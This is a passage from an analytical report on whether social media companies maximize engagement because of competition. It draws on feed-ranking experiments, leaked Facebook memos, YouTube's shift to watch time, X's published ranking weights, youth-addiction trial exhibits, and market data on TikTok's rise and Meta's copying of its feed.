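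Researchers also usually measure an app's value by the payment someone would need to give it up while others keep it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that others keep the app. They ran experiments with college students, whose answers had real financial consequences. By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram were worth having, but part of the payment compensates the person for being left out. A student who quits TikTok alone misses what her friends are talking about, and she would miss much less if they all quit together.

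When Bursztyn and colleagues included these downsides of being a nonuser, the students' welfare from the platforms turned negative. This is a collective trap, in which active users would prefer the platform not to exist. The estimate of $2.10 a day for Instagram is consistent with this, because it measures what the app is worth to one person while everyone else stays on it. College students may be under more social pressure to use these apps than most people, so the negative result may not hold for older users. The result also covers the whole app, including messaging and social life, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

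A collective trap protects the company that makes the product. Its users may wish the product did not exist, but that does not reduce the company's audience or revenue as long as each user has to leave alone.

### Ranking for something other than engagement

The experiments with chronological feeds discard ranking altogether, which few companies would consider. Stray and colleagues tested milder changes that keep a personalized feed. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 American adults used Facebook, X and Reddit on their computers with a browser extension installed. The extension took the first 30 to 50 posts that the platform had selected and, in five of the six groups, altered them before they appeared on the screen. The five alternative rankers, most of which used language models to classify posts, worked as follows:

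- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions people do not expect of them.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable and engaging, as a language model judged it.
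- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, matched to the user's interests.

Each ranker had roughly 1,300 to 1,450 participants, and about 2,700 people kept the platforms' own ranking. Averaged over the five rankers, active use per person fell by 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (19 seconds) on X.

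The gain on X is more surprising. If a platform has already tuned its feed to keep people for as long as possible, any change should reduce time spent, as happened on Facebook. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. X may have gained because it had been optimizing for something other than time spent. The formula it published in 2023 gave by far the largest positive weights to replies, and a post that provokes a reply does not necessarily keep people reading. *Diverse Approval* was the exception and significantly reduced time on X.

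The rankers also reduced affective polarization, or how much people favour their own party's supporters over the other party's. Participants rated both sides on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two ratings shrank by about 1.5 points. *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* were the only two rankers with individually significant effects. The rankers did not measurably improve well-being or knowledge of the news.

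On average, people with an altered feed reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of the decline. Negative news can be depressing, and both rankers added posts from accounts the user had not chosen to follow. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five for a company worried about losing users.

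According to Stray and colleagues, a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) provided causal evidence that toxic content attracts more engagement. A platform that hides it should expect to lose some engagement. Yet the ranker *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* appeared to increase time on X while reducing it on Facebook and Reddit. The two studies are compatible if toxic posts attract replies and clicks but drive some people off the site, although neither proves that this happened. The ranker also promoted constructive posts, so the absence of toxic ones may not explain the extra time on X.

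Results on polarization also conflict. The Meta experiments found no effect, while Piccardi and colleagues (2025) found that moving polarizing posts down the feed on X reduced the gap in ratings by 2.1 points in ten days. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the Meta experiments could reliably rule out only effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. The 1.5-point reduction that Stray and colleagues found came with a fall of 0.027 standard deviations in their polarization index, and an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected in the Meta experiments. The treatments also differed. A chronological feed removes uncivil posts and brings in untrustworthy ones, whereas the later experiments targeted hostility directly.

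It is harder to say how much the results on time should influence a company. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also worked on posts that the platform's recommender system had already chosen, so engagement ranking had still largely assembled the feed. The results show that a company can adjust the top of such a feed without reducing time spent by much. Replacing the objective behind the whole feed might reduce it much more.

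A platform could still benefit from a small loss of daily use if people remained users for longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* is optimistic about this kind of trade-off, and argues that non-engagement signals can improve outcomes for both platforms and society. It reports on a one-day workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia, who between them represented seven large platforms. They started from 20 propositions drawn from public information and personal experience. The obstacles include scarce or poor data, since few users answer surveys, and trade-offs that are hard to measure. The participants had practical experience that outside academics lack, but outsiders cannot check their consensus as they could check a published trial.

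The published trials are mostly too short to settle whether maximizing engagement drives users away. Suppose that 2% of users leave a restrained platform each month and 2.5% leave a maximizing one. After three months, the restrained platform has kept 94.1% of its original users and the maximizing one 92.7%, a difference that a modest experiment could miss. After five years, the figures are 30% and 22%. The experiment by Stray and colleagues lasted six months. They infer that it probably captured the settled effects, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But six months, though long enough for people to change their habits, may not be long enough for them to leave. Meta has run a test without advertisements for more than a decade, which shows that a platform could also keep a group on a different ranking for years.

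### One user's feed and everyone's feed

All of these feed experiments changed what some users saw while most others kept the normal product, so they provide limited evidence about what happens when a company changes its ranking for everyone.

Iyer points out that participants with a chronological feed on Facebook still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked by engagement. Those friends had found things to share, and argued about them, on their ranked feeds. If everyone had a chronological feed, people might share less, leaving less for their friends to read, and time spent could fall by more than 20%. Network effects could also help a restrained company. Stray and colleagues expect less polarized users to share less polarizing material, which would make the feeds of people around them calmer too.

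Creators, too, would respond to a change across the whole platform, but not to one that reaches a few thousand people. Milli and colleagues argue, about the null results from Facebook and Instagram, that a ranking algorithm may affect attitudes by changing what people produce, which an experiment on individual feeds holds fixed.

The effects of ranking can also persist after it is switched off. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that users who had the ranked feed started following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological one, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). After years of ranking, a user's chronological feed is therefore partly a product of ranking, so an experiment that switches the algorithm off for a few weeks may understate its effects.

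The same paper analyses a whole network of users and political leaders to try to overcome some of these limits. In this analysis of a hypothetical switch to a chronological feed, engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across the leaders people already follow, and the debate becomes less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in individuals' partisanship or affective polarization after a switch to the chronological feed, so a change can appear in the network without appearing in its members' opinions. The network analysis lets users see only leaders they have already retweeted, so it leaves out new accounts they might discover.

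The experiments on switching have a related limit. When Aridor blocked Instagram for one person, her friends stayed there, so she had a reason to wait for the block to end. If the app closed for everyone, groups of friends could move to a rival together. Aridor therefore treats his estimates as a lower bound on how much time rivals would gain from a longer shutdown. Another experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues supports his reasoning. Goodman and colleagues report that people's valuations of other social apps rose more under a collective TikTok ban than when they had to give up TikTok alone.

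These experiments are even less able to measure the effect of restraint by the whole industry. Participants who tired of a chronological Instagram could open TikTok, which was as absorbing as ever. If a law had made TikTok and YouTube less absorbing at the same time, fewer of the lost minutes would have gone there, and Instagram might have kept more of them. The measured loss of 10% to 20% is therefore the loss when rivals carry on as before. Researchers cannot test an industry-wide change by randomizing individual users, and the closest substitutes are bans and outages that affect everyone at once.

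## What company documents show about choosing engagement over restraint

A company can change its feed for everyone and see how users and creators respond, which outside researchers cannot do. Some of what the companies learned has reached the public through their own publications, leaked papers, released code and court exhibits. None of these is a fair sample, because companies publish what reflects well on them, while leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers pick out what reflects badly. Gizmodo, introducing leaked Facebook papers on ranking, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". Internal papers are also better evidence of what people intended than of what happened, unless they report a test.

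### YouTube's changes of objective

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the system maximized clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives an example. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The frustrated viewer would try several more videos, and the system counted every click as a success.

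On March 15, 2012, YouTube switched to watch time as the deciding factor. Views fell by about 20% in one day, but just as many people visited the site, and they watched for longer. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* reports that total viewing time rose "immediately" and kept rising as engineers made further adjustments. By May, average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, though some of that growth may have come before the change. Some creators lost their income. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and would now have to go back to work.

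YouTube had replaced clicks with watch time, a measure worth more to its advertising business. It then set a target of a billion hours watched a day by 2016, according to Dawn. That was more than seven times the 2012 level of about 130 million hours a day, or 4 billion a month. In 2016 the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin published a paper on the recommender system. When training their ranking model, they gave more weight to videos that people had watched for longer, so that its output approximated expected watch time.

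YouTube justified using watch time by saying that people who watch more are happier with what they find. That inference is reasonable when the alternative is counting clicks on misleading thumbnails. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions can get longer while the user's welfare falls to zero, and watch time alone would not reveal the decline.

In 2019 YouTube moved towards accepting this objection. In January it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In April, Fortune (2019) reported that the company was introducing a measure called "quality watch time" to reward videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public, and to answer criticism that the service was addictive. YouTube had not yet decided how the measure would work, so the report is evidence only of a change in intention.

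A strategy paper from the same year suggests that the older aim survived. *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026), a collection of exhibits from the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, describes the paper as an admission that driving daily use was incompatible with digital well-being. The group concludes that YouTube chose use over health. But it selected the exhibits to make a case against the company, and the strategy paper may record one side of a debate rather than a decision.

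### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would prioritize posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. At the end of the month, he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. That drop came from changes made in late 2017, so it does not measure the effect of the new ranking.

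The company also had a less public motive, because staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drew on leaked memos to report this fear and a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. In a training video, one employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the risk that they would leave an app that was bad for them.

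Facebook measured success with a point system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. According to CNN Business, staff asked in an internal note from December 2017 how to use rigorous research to choose these values "in a little over one month". Facebook told CNN that it had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch.

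The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. This is the best evidence in the leaked papers that a company can profit from accepting less time spent on its platform. However, Facebook still sought engagement. It now favored comments and shares over viewing, and its formula did not distinguish friendly exchanges from quarrels.

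Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained about the new ranking in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before applying the multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One party's team in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

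BuzzFeed and political parties both had reasons to blame Facebook's algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party can excuse its own attacks by pointing to the ranking. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar view. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and one called the approach "an increasing liability". Many users they surveyed that summer thought their feeds had become worse.

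Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to what its ranking rewarded. Experiments on individual feeds don't capture that adaptation, but there was also no comparable platform still using the old ranking to measure it against.

### Fixes adopted and refused

Facebook's staff proposed several remedies. One concerned "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or reshare it. Another concerned the angry emoji. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the value of a like because it suggested a stronger emotional response. DeepLearning.AI's *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes what happened when the company reduced the angry emoji's weight.

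| Change | What Facebook found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Less false content in early tests | Adopted in spring 2020 |
| Reduce it for other posts too | Zuckerberg feared a loss of engagement | Not adopted broadly in 2020 |
| Reduce the weight of the angry reaction | Less misinformation and low-quality news; users disliked receiving the reaction | Adopted, with the weight finally cut to zero |
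| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Users' survey answers prompted a wider effort to show less politics | Tests expanded in August 2021 |

The refusal is the clearest case of a company putting engagement before a known remedy. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the broader change, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her memo does not show how much the change would have reduced engagement.

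For a rough comparison, hiding every reshared post cut time on Facebook by about 5% in the 2020 election experiment. Stepanov's proposal only removed a boost from some reshares, so it would probably have reduced time by less. But Zuckerberg was concerned about interactions, and a change to reshares could reduce those by more than it reduced time.

Facebook could accept the narrower fixes because they left most of the feed unchanged. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, gave a similar reason for the 2021 change, saying that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He also argued that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook employed an integrity team to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The later experiments that found no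 effect on polarization support Stone's denial, but the data scientists' warnings were mostly about what the ranking encouraged people to post.

### The weights X has published

X has released its ranking weights, which outsiders otherwise see only in leaks. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the 2023 values. The August 13, 2026 release is much fuller. Antipov (2026) explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that it included the weights in use, while earlier versions of the new system's code were mostly demonstrations. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces how the code applies the weights.

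| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | — | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | — | 0.004 |
| Muting, blocking or "not interested" | −74 | −31.2 to −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

On paper, X has reduced how much replies add to a post's score and how much negative reactions subtract from it. A 0.1% chance of a report now cancels out a 47% chance of a like, down from 74%. An expected minute spent on a post also adds 0.24 to its score, about as much as a 48% chance of a like.

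X's cut to the weight of replies does not apply to all of them. When two users follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight of a reply to an original post, bringing it to 20, above the standard weight in 2023. But the 2023 formula gave an extra 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. X has changed which conversations it favors, but the weights alone do not show whether it now favors conversation more or less overall.

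The day after the release, X's engineers added a note on how to read the weights. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of reactions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as many people had concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, reports would subtract 0.234 points on average for every 0.5 that likes add. A large weight can therefore compensate for an action's rarity. The weight of 20 for copying a link may reflect how rarely people do it as well as how much X values it.

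Other steps in the code counteract the engagement score. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, reduces the score of each further post by the same author and rearranges the results so that neighboring posts are less alike. The code does not show how these steps affect how much people use X. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X also withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X's release gives exact settings but little about the arguments and test results behind them, which is nearly the reverse of Facebook's leaked memos.

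### Trial exhibits on teenage users

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media revealed unpublished company documents. In February and March 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified as KGM, who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. The jury found Meta and Google liable.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, focused on targets for time spent. He showed emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*. Another email, which Good Morning America (2026) dated to 2016, gave a goal of a 12% increase over three years. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company once had such goals but said "we changed that". He had decided that teams should not have specific time goals, assuming that people will do more of anything they find valuable.

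The documents' dates partly support him. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* notes that most of the documents about time spent came from 2017 or 2018. But in a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his main goal was cultural relevance "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". The news aggregator Particle, in *Court Docs Show Instagram Tracked Rising Use, Prioritized Teens*, reports "milestones" for average daily use of 40 minutes in 2023 and 46 in 2026, which would be a 15% rise. A company can track time spent without telling anyone to increase it, but that distinction matters less if it judges a senior executive by that figure.

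Other exhibits concerned children below Instagram's minimum age of 13. A 2018 document contained the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back, but news reports disagree about the comparison. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) compares them with older users of Facebook. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) compares their return to Instagram with their return to competing apps. The first version would show that Meta knew how valuable young children were to it, and the second that it was also beating its rivals for them.

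Zuckerberg made a related complaint on the stand, saying he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. WBHM, which carried the same report, quotes him telling Lanier, "You're mischaracterizing what I'm saying." His complaint is strongest against stray remarks. Fortune (2026) reports that Lanier also showed jurors a message in which a Meta employee called Instagram "like a drug" and its staff "basically pushers". That message is evidence of what one employee thought. A performance review or a launch condition set by the chief executive is stronger evidence because it guided what people at the company did.

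YouTube disputed this description of its product. Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" but "to give people the most value", according to Channels TV (2026). YouTube wrote in 2012 that it favored videos that would increase the time people spent on YouTube, so his denial is credible only if the objective has changed since. Google's lawyer also said that KGM had averaged just 29 minutes a day on YouTube over five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). Her usage is relevant to whether YouTube harmed her, but it is weak evidence of what the company's engineers were trying to do.

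Meta's main defense was its safety features, including separate Instagram accounts for teenagers with stronger privacy settings and limits on messages and content. In a second trial, which several states brought in Oakland in August 2026, Mosseri defended the company's progress before a settlement ended the case. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, had testified the week before that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them. He argued that Meta makes no money from people who put the product down (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

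Béjar's account is an insider's judgment, and he did not estimate what any safety measure would have cost. Meta's own research gives some support to critics who call the features window dressing. In "Project Myst", the company surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Lanier told the jury it found that parental supervision and controls made little difference to teenagers' use, and that teenagers who had been through trauma or stress were especially vulnerable. This is a plaintiff's summary, and a survey alone cannot separate the effect of parental controls from the effect of the kind of family that uses them.

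### How often a rival is the reason

The companies' papers seldom mention rivals as the reason for a decision. They ought to if platforms maximize engagement because they fear losing users to one another. YouTube's 2012 post compared its audience with television's and named no other website. In a 2015 interview, three years after YouTube's change, Goodrow seemed frustrated that the press compared YouTube with Facebook by counting video views, but Business Insider noted that he did not name Facebook explicitly. Facebook's 2018 memos were about falling interaction on Facebook itself. Stepanov's account of the 2020 refusal also centered on the company's own numbers.

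Zuckerberg gave competition as a reason for measuring time spent, testifying that a company has few other ways to judge its progress against competitors. The absence of competitors' names from the documents is therefore weaker evidence that competition was unimportant, because a manager who sees comments or minutes falling may be seeing the effect of a rival without knowing which one. Lawyers trying to prove that a company knowingly harmed children also have little reason to show a jury documents showing that it feared TikTok, because this might make its conduct look more excusable.

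The most direct comparison with rivals in the exhibits is about restraint. YouTube's youth product managers warned in an internal document that "we fall behind most popular Social Media Platforms" in time limits and in showing users how much they watch, and used competitors' safety features to argue for improving YouTube's own. Companies may therefore copy one another's limits as well as their feeds, at least when users can ignore the limits and the ranking score doesn't change.

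## Market records: TikTok's rise, the copying of its feed and the fate of restrained rivals

The companies' documents don't make clear how far fear of a rival pushed them to maximize engagement, but market records show what established platforms did when a more absorbing competitor arrived. TikTok built its app around a recommended feed from the start, while Facebook and Instagram still mostly showed people their friends' posts. If such a feed were a losing strategy, TikTok should have struggled to keep its users, and its rivals should not have copied it.

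### TikTok's growth

TikTok had about 55 million monthly users worldwide in January 2018 and 689 million in July 2020, according to CnTechPost's *TikTok says it has 100 million monthly active users in US* (2020). Its monthly users in the United States grew from 11 million to 92 million over almost the same period. PYMNTS reported that TikTok disclosed the figures in a lawsuit challenging the Trump administration's attempt to ban it. The company had a reason to show how many Americans would lose the app, though it also had to avoid misleading the court.

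ByteDance, TikTok's owner, bought some of the early growth. In 2017 it acquired Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app popular with American teenagers, and in August 2018 it merged the app into TikTok. The American figures begin before the merger, so the earliest probably include Musical.ly's users. But most of the growth came after the merger. The number of users worldwide rose from 271 million at the end of 2018 to 689 million 19 months later.

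Recent worldwide totals are less reliable. TikTok claimed a billion monthly users in 2021, and an outside estimate put the number at 1.6 billion in 2023, but TikTok has published no usage data to confirm either figure, according to Social Media Today's *Meta still has widest social media reach*. TikTok's regional reports are more reliable. Its EU audience grew from 135.9 million in October 2023 to 178 million in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data*. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok continues to add users in EU* that this audience was still growing in August 2026.

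TikTok's growth is easier to link to its recommender system than any rival's is. Users spend more than 70% of their time on the algorithmic For You feed and about 1% in a tab for friends' videos, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in *FTC v. Meta*, an antitrust case. Business Today's *Digital surge* puts average use at 97 minutes a day for TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, compared with 85 for YouTube and between 67 and 73 for Facebook and Instagram. It doesn't name the source of these estimates, so they are only a rough guide.

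### The copies

Meta was losing users' time to TikTok before it had a similar product. As TikTok spread among young American adults, they cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4% to 7%, and by 17% to 26% among those who had installed TikTok. Meta's board had already seen a forecast that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

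The responses came quickly:

- **August 2020:** Instagram launched Reels, a feed of short videos from strangers.
- **September 2020:** YouTube began testing Shorts in India, and brought it to the United States in March 2021.
- **November 2020:** Snapchat launched Spotlight.
- **2021:** Facebook added its own version of Reels.
- **July 2022:** Facebook made a feed with recommended posts its home screen and moved the newest posts from friends to a separate tab.

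TikTok told Australian regulators that its own videos, Meta's Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Meta seems to have copied the objective as well as the format. The court found that Meta aims to get people to spend as much time on its apps as possible and tunes its algorithms accordingly. This finding is in tension with Zuckerberg's later testimony that the company had dropped its goals for time spent, though the two don't strictly contradict each other.

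Meta spent about $4 billion in 2024 on Reels, its copy of TikTok's feed, and expected to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. It also gave up advertising revenue by showing fewer advertisements among Reels than elsewhere in its apps. An internal TikTok document estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Meta's willingness to lose money in the short term to keep people's attention is strong evidence that it expected engagement to pay later, but it doesn't show that Meta was better off than it would have been without TikTok.

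Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users to measure the feature's effect. People with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Instagram's head, Mosseri, called Reels the most successful series of features in his 17 years at the company, as measured by this kind of test. A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

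The more absorbing product kept more of its users, and this result matters most for the theory that a more absorbing feed eventually drives people away. If both effects lasted, an average user would give Instagram about 56% more attention over their whole stay (1.48 divided by 0.95). However, people without Reels could find the format on TikTok, so some may have left because Instagram lacked something its rivals had. The test also measures the effect of having short recommended videos at all, not the effect of tuning their ranking harder for engagement.

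### Instagram's retreat in July 2022

In mid-2022 Instagram was testing a full-screen feed like TikTok's and mixing more recommended posts in with those from people's friends. Many users complained. Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, two of the most followed people on the app, shared a post asking the company to "make Instagram Instagram again". On July 28 Mosseri said Instagram would end the test and temporarily show fewer recommended posts.

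The retreat was brief. The day before Mosseri's announcement, Zuckerberg had told investors that recommended posts made up about 15% of Facebook's feed and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. In April 2024 he said that share had reached about 30%, and that AI recommended more than half of what people saw on Instagram. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. The share of Instagram time spent on Reels had more than tripled in two years.

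So Instagram backed down on the design that people could see and complain about, but went ahead with the change in what it recommended. This did the company no obvious harm. The court treated the gap between users' complaints and their behavior as a sign that they wanted Reels, whatever they said in surveys. It cited a Facebook experiment that put 20% more friends' content in some feeds and 20% less in others, with almost no effect on time spent.

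That experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because original posts from friends make up fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed. If the share was about that size during the test, a 20% change would have altered about three posts in every hundred. Time spent also doesn't show what people want if they watch more than they would choose on reflection, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues allows. The judge didn't need to resolve that, because under antitrust law he had to determine which products people switch between, not whether switching made them happier.

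Instagram also had fewer friends' posts to show because people had moved to group chats and private messages. On Facebook, only about one in 20 active users posts something original to the feed on a given day. According to an internal Instagram presentation, this shortage explained the decline, and ranking probably did not. Ranking may have contributed indirectly, since people have less reason to post when strangers' videos crowd out their photographs, but the presentation includes no measure of that effect.

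### The ruling in *FTC v. Meta*

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, arguing that it had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC counted only Snapchat and a small network called MeWe as Meta's competitors in that market. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency on November 18, 2025. He found that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market, where Meta has about 30% of the time people spend. Even with YouTube excluded, the FTC's expert estimated Meta's share at 54%, and it had been falling.

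These exhibits often name rivals, which the exhibits in the trials over teenagers' use of social media seldom do. Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer, testified that he and his colleagues discussed TikTok every week. At monthly dinners for the company's leaders, Mosseri had to begin with a report on TikTok's growth and Meta's progress with Reels. One message from 2020 called TikTok a threat to "our entire family of apps".

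The lawyers' incentives were also reversed, because Meta needed to show that it feared TikTok to defeat a monopoly claim. But the antitrust exhibits were written before the trial, and Meta spent billions acting on them. The evidence in them that competition pushed Meta towards recommended video outweighs the absence of such evidence from the other exhibits.

The FTC appealed its loss to Meta in January 2026 (Verdict, *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*). The agency argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replied in August that the judge was right to consider current competition (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). The appeals court will hear oral arguments in January 2027 (Perlman,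 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). A reversal on timing would not change the evidence about how people move between apps.

### Bans and outages

Some of that evidence comes from occasions when an app vanished for everyone at once.

| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| YouTube fails for 90 minutes, October 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India bans TikTok, June 2020 | After nine months, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
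| Meta's apps fail for several hours, October 2021 | Turned most to TikTok, then to YouTube |
| TikTok goes offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook, depending on the data used |

India's TikTok ban is the most informative because it lasted. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared India with an average of other countries, weighted so that their use of Meta's apps followed the same trend as India's before the ban. In the comparison group, time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose by about 25%. Time on Instagram in India rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, so the ban seems to have doubled it (2.5 divided by 1.25).

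That estimate is probably too high for what TikTok alone had been taking. Instagram launched Reels in India within days of the ban, so the estimate may also include the effect of the new product. The gap also kept widening for months, perhaps because people were slowly changing their habits or because something else was happening in India. The short outages are too brief for a new product to affect the result, but they probably give too low an estimate because many people will wait half a day for an app to return.

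All four events show that these companies take users' time from one another, as the model of business stealing requires. They don't show how much of the lost time went offline, though the payment experiments suggest that a large share did. Like those experiments, the events involved the loss of a whole app rather than a feed becoming less engaging.

India's government cited national security, not addictive design, when it banned TikTok, so the ban was not a punishment for maximizing engagement. But it does show how penalizing only one company can benefit its rivals. Indians spent much more time on Meta's apps after the ban, and Meta had a strong incentive to offer them a feed like TikTok's.

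### Revenue and users since 2017

The companies' annual reports give the following revenues, in billions of dollars. The YouTube figures cover advertising only and leave out subscriptions.

| Year | Meta | YouTube | Snap | Pinterest | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 40.7 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2018 | 55.8 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 2019 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 86.0 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
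| 2021 | 117.9 | 28.8 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 116.6 | 29.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | — |
| 2023 | 134.9 | 31.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | — |
| 2024 | 164.5 | 36.1 | 5.4 | 3.6 | — |
| 2025 | 201.0 | 40.4 | 5.9 | 4.2 | — |

Twitter, now X, stopped publishing annual results after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. ByteDance is also private. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $155 billion, most of it from China, so the total is a poor guide to what TikTok earns.

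Meta's revenue has nearly quintupled since 2017 and was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026. It grew even as Meta's share of users' time fell, so Meta and TikTok could both gain. That makes it hard to argue that the market punished either company.

User numbers rose as well. The figures for 2017 are the companies' own, and the latest ones come from Social Media Today.

| Service | Monthly users in 2017 | Latest figure |
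|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2.1 billion | Over 3 billion |
| Instagram | 800 million | 3 billion |
| YouTube | 1.5 billion | 2.7 billion (outside estimate) |
| Pinterest | 216 million | 631 million |
| Twitter, now X | 330 million | 550 million |

Snapchat reported only daily users in 2017, when it had 187 million, so that figure can't be compared with the 956 million monthly users it reports now. The one warning sign for Meta came in the first quarter of 2026, when the number of people using its apps fell to 3.56 billion, the first decline since it began reporting the figure, although the third-quarter count was again higher than a year earlier. Meta already reaches so much of the world that a small decline may only mean it is running out of new people to add.

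### Companies that held back

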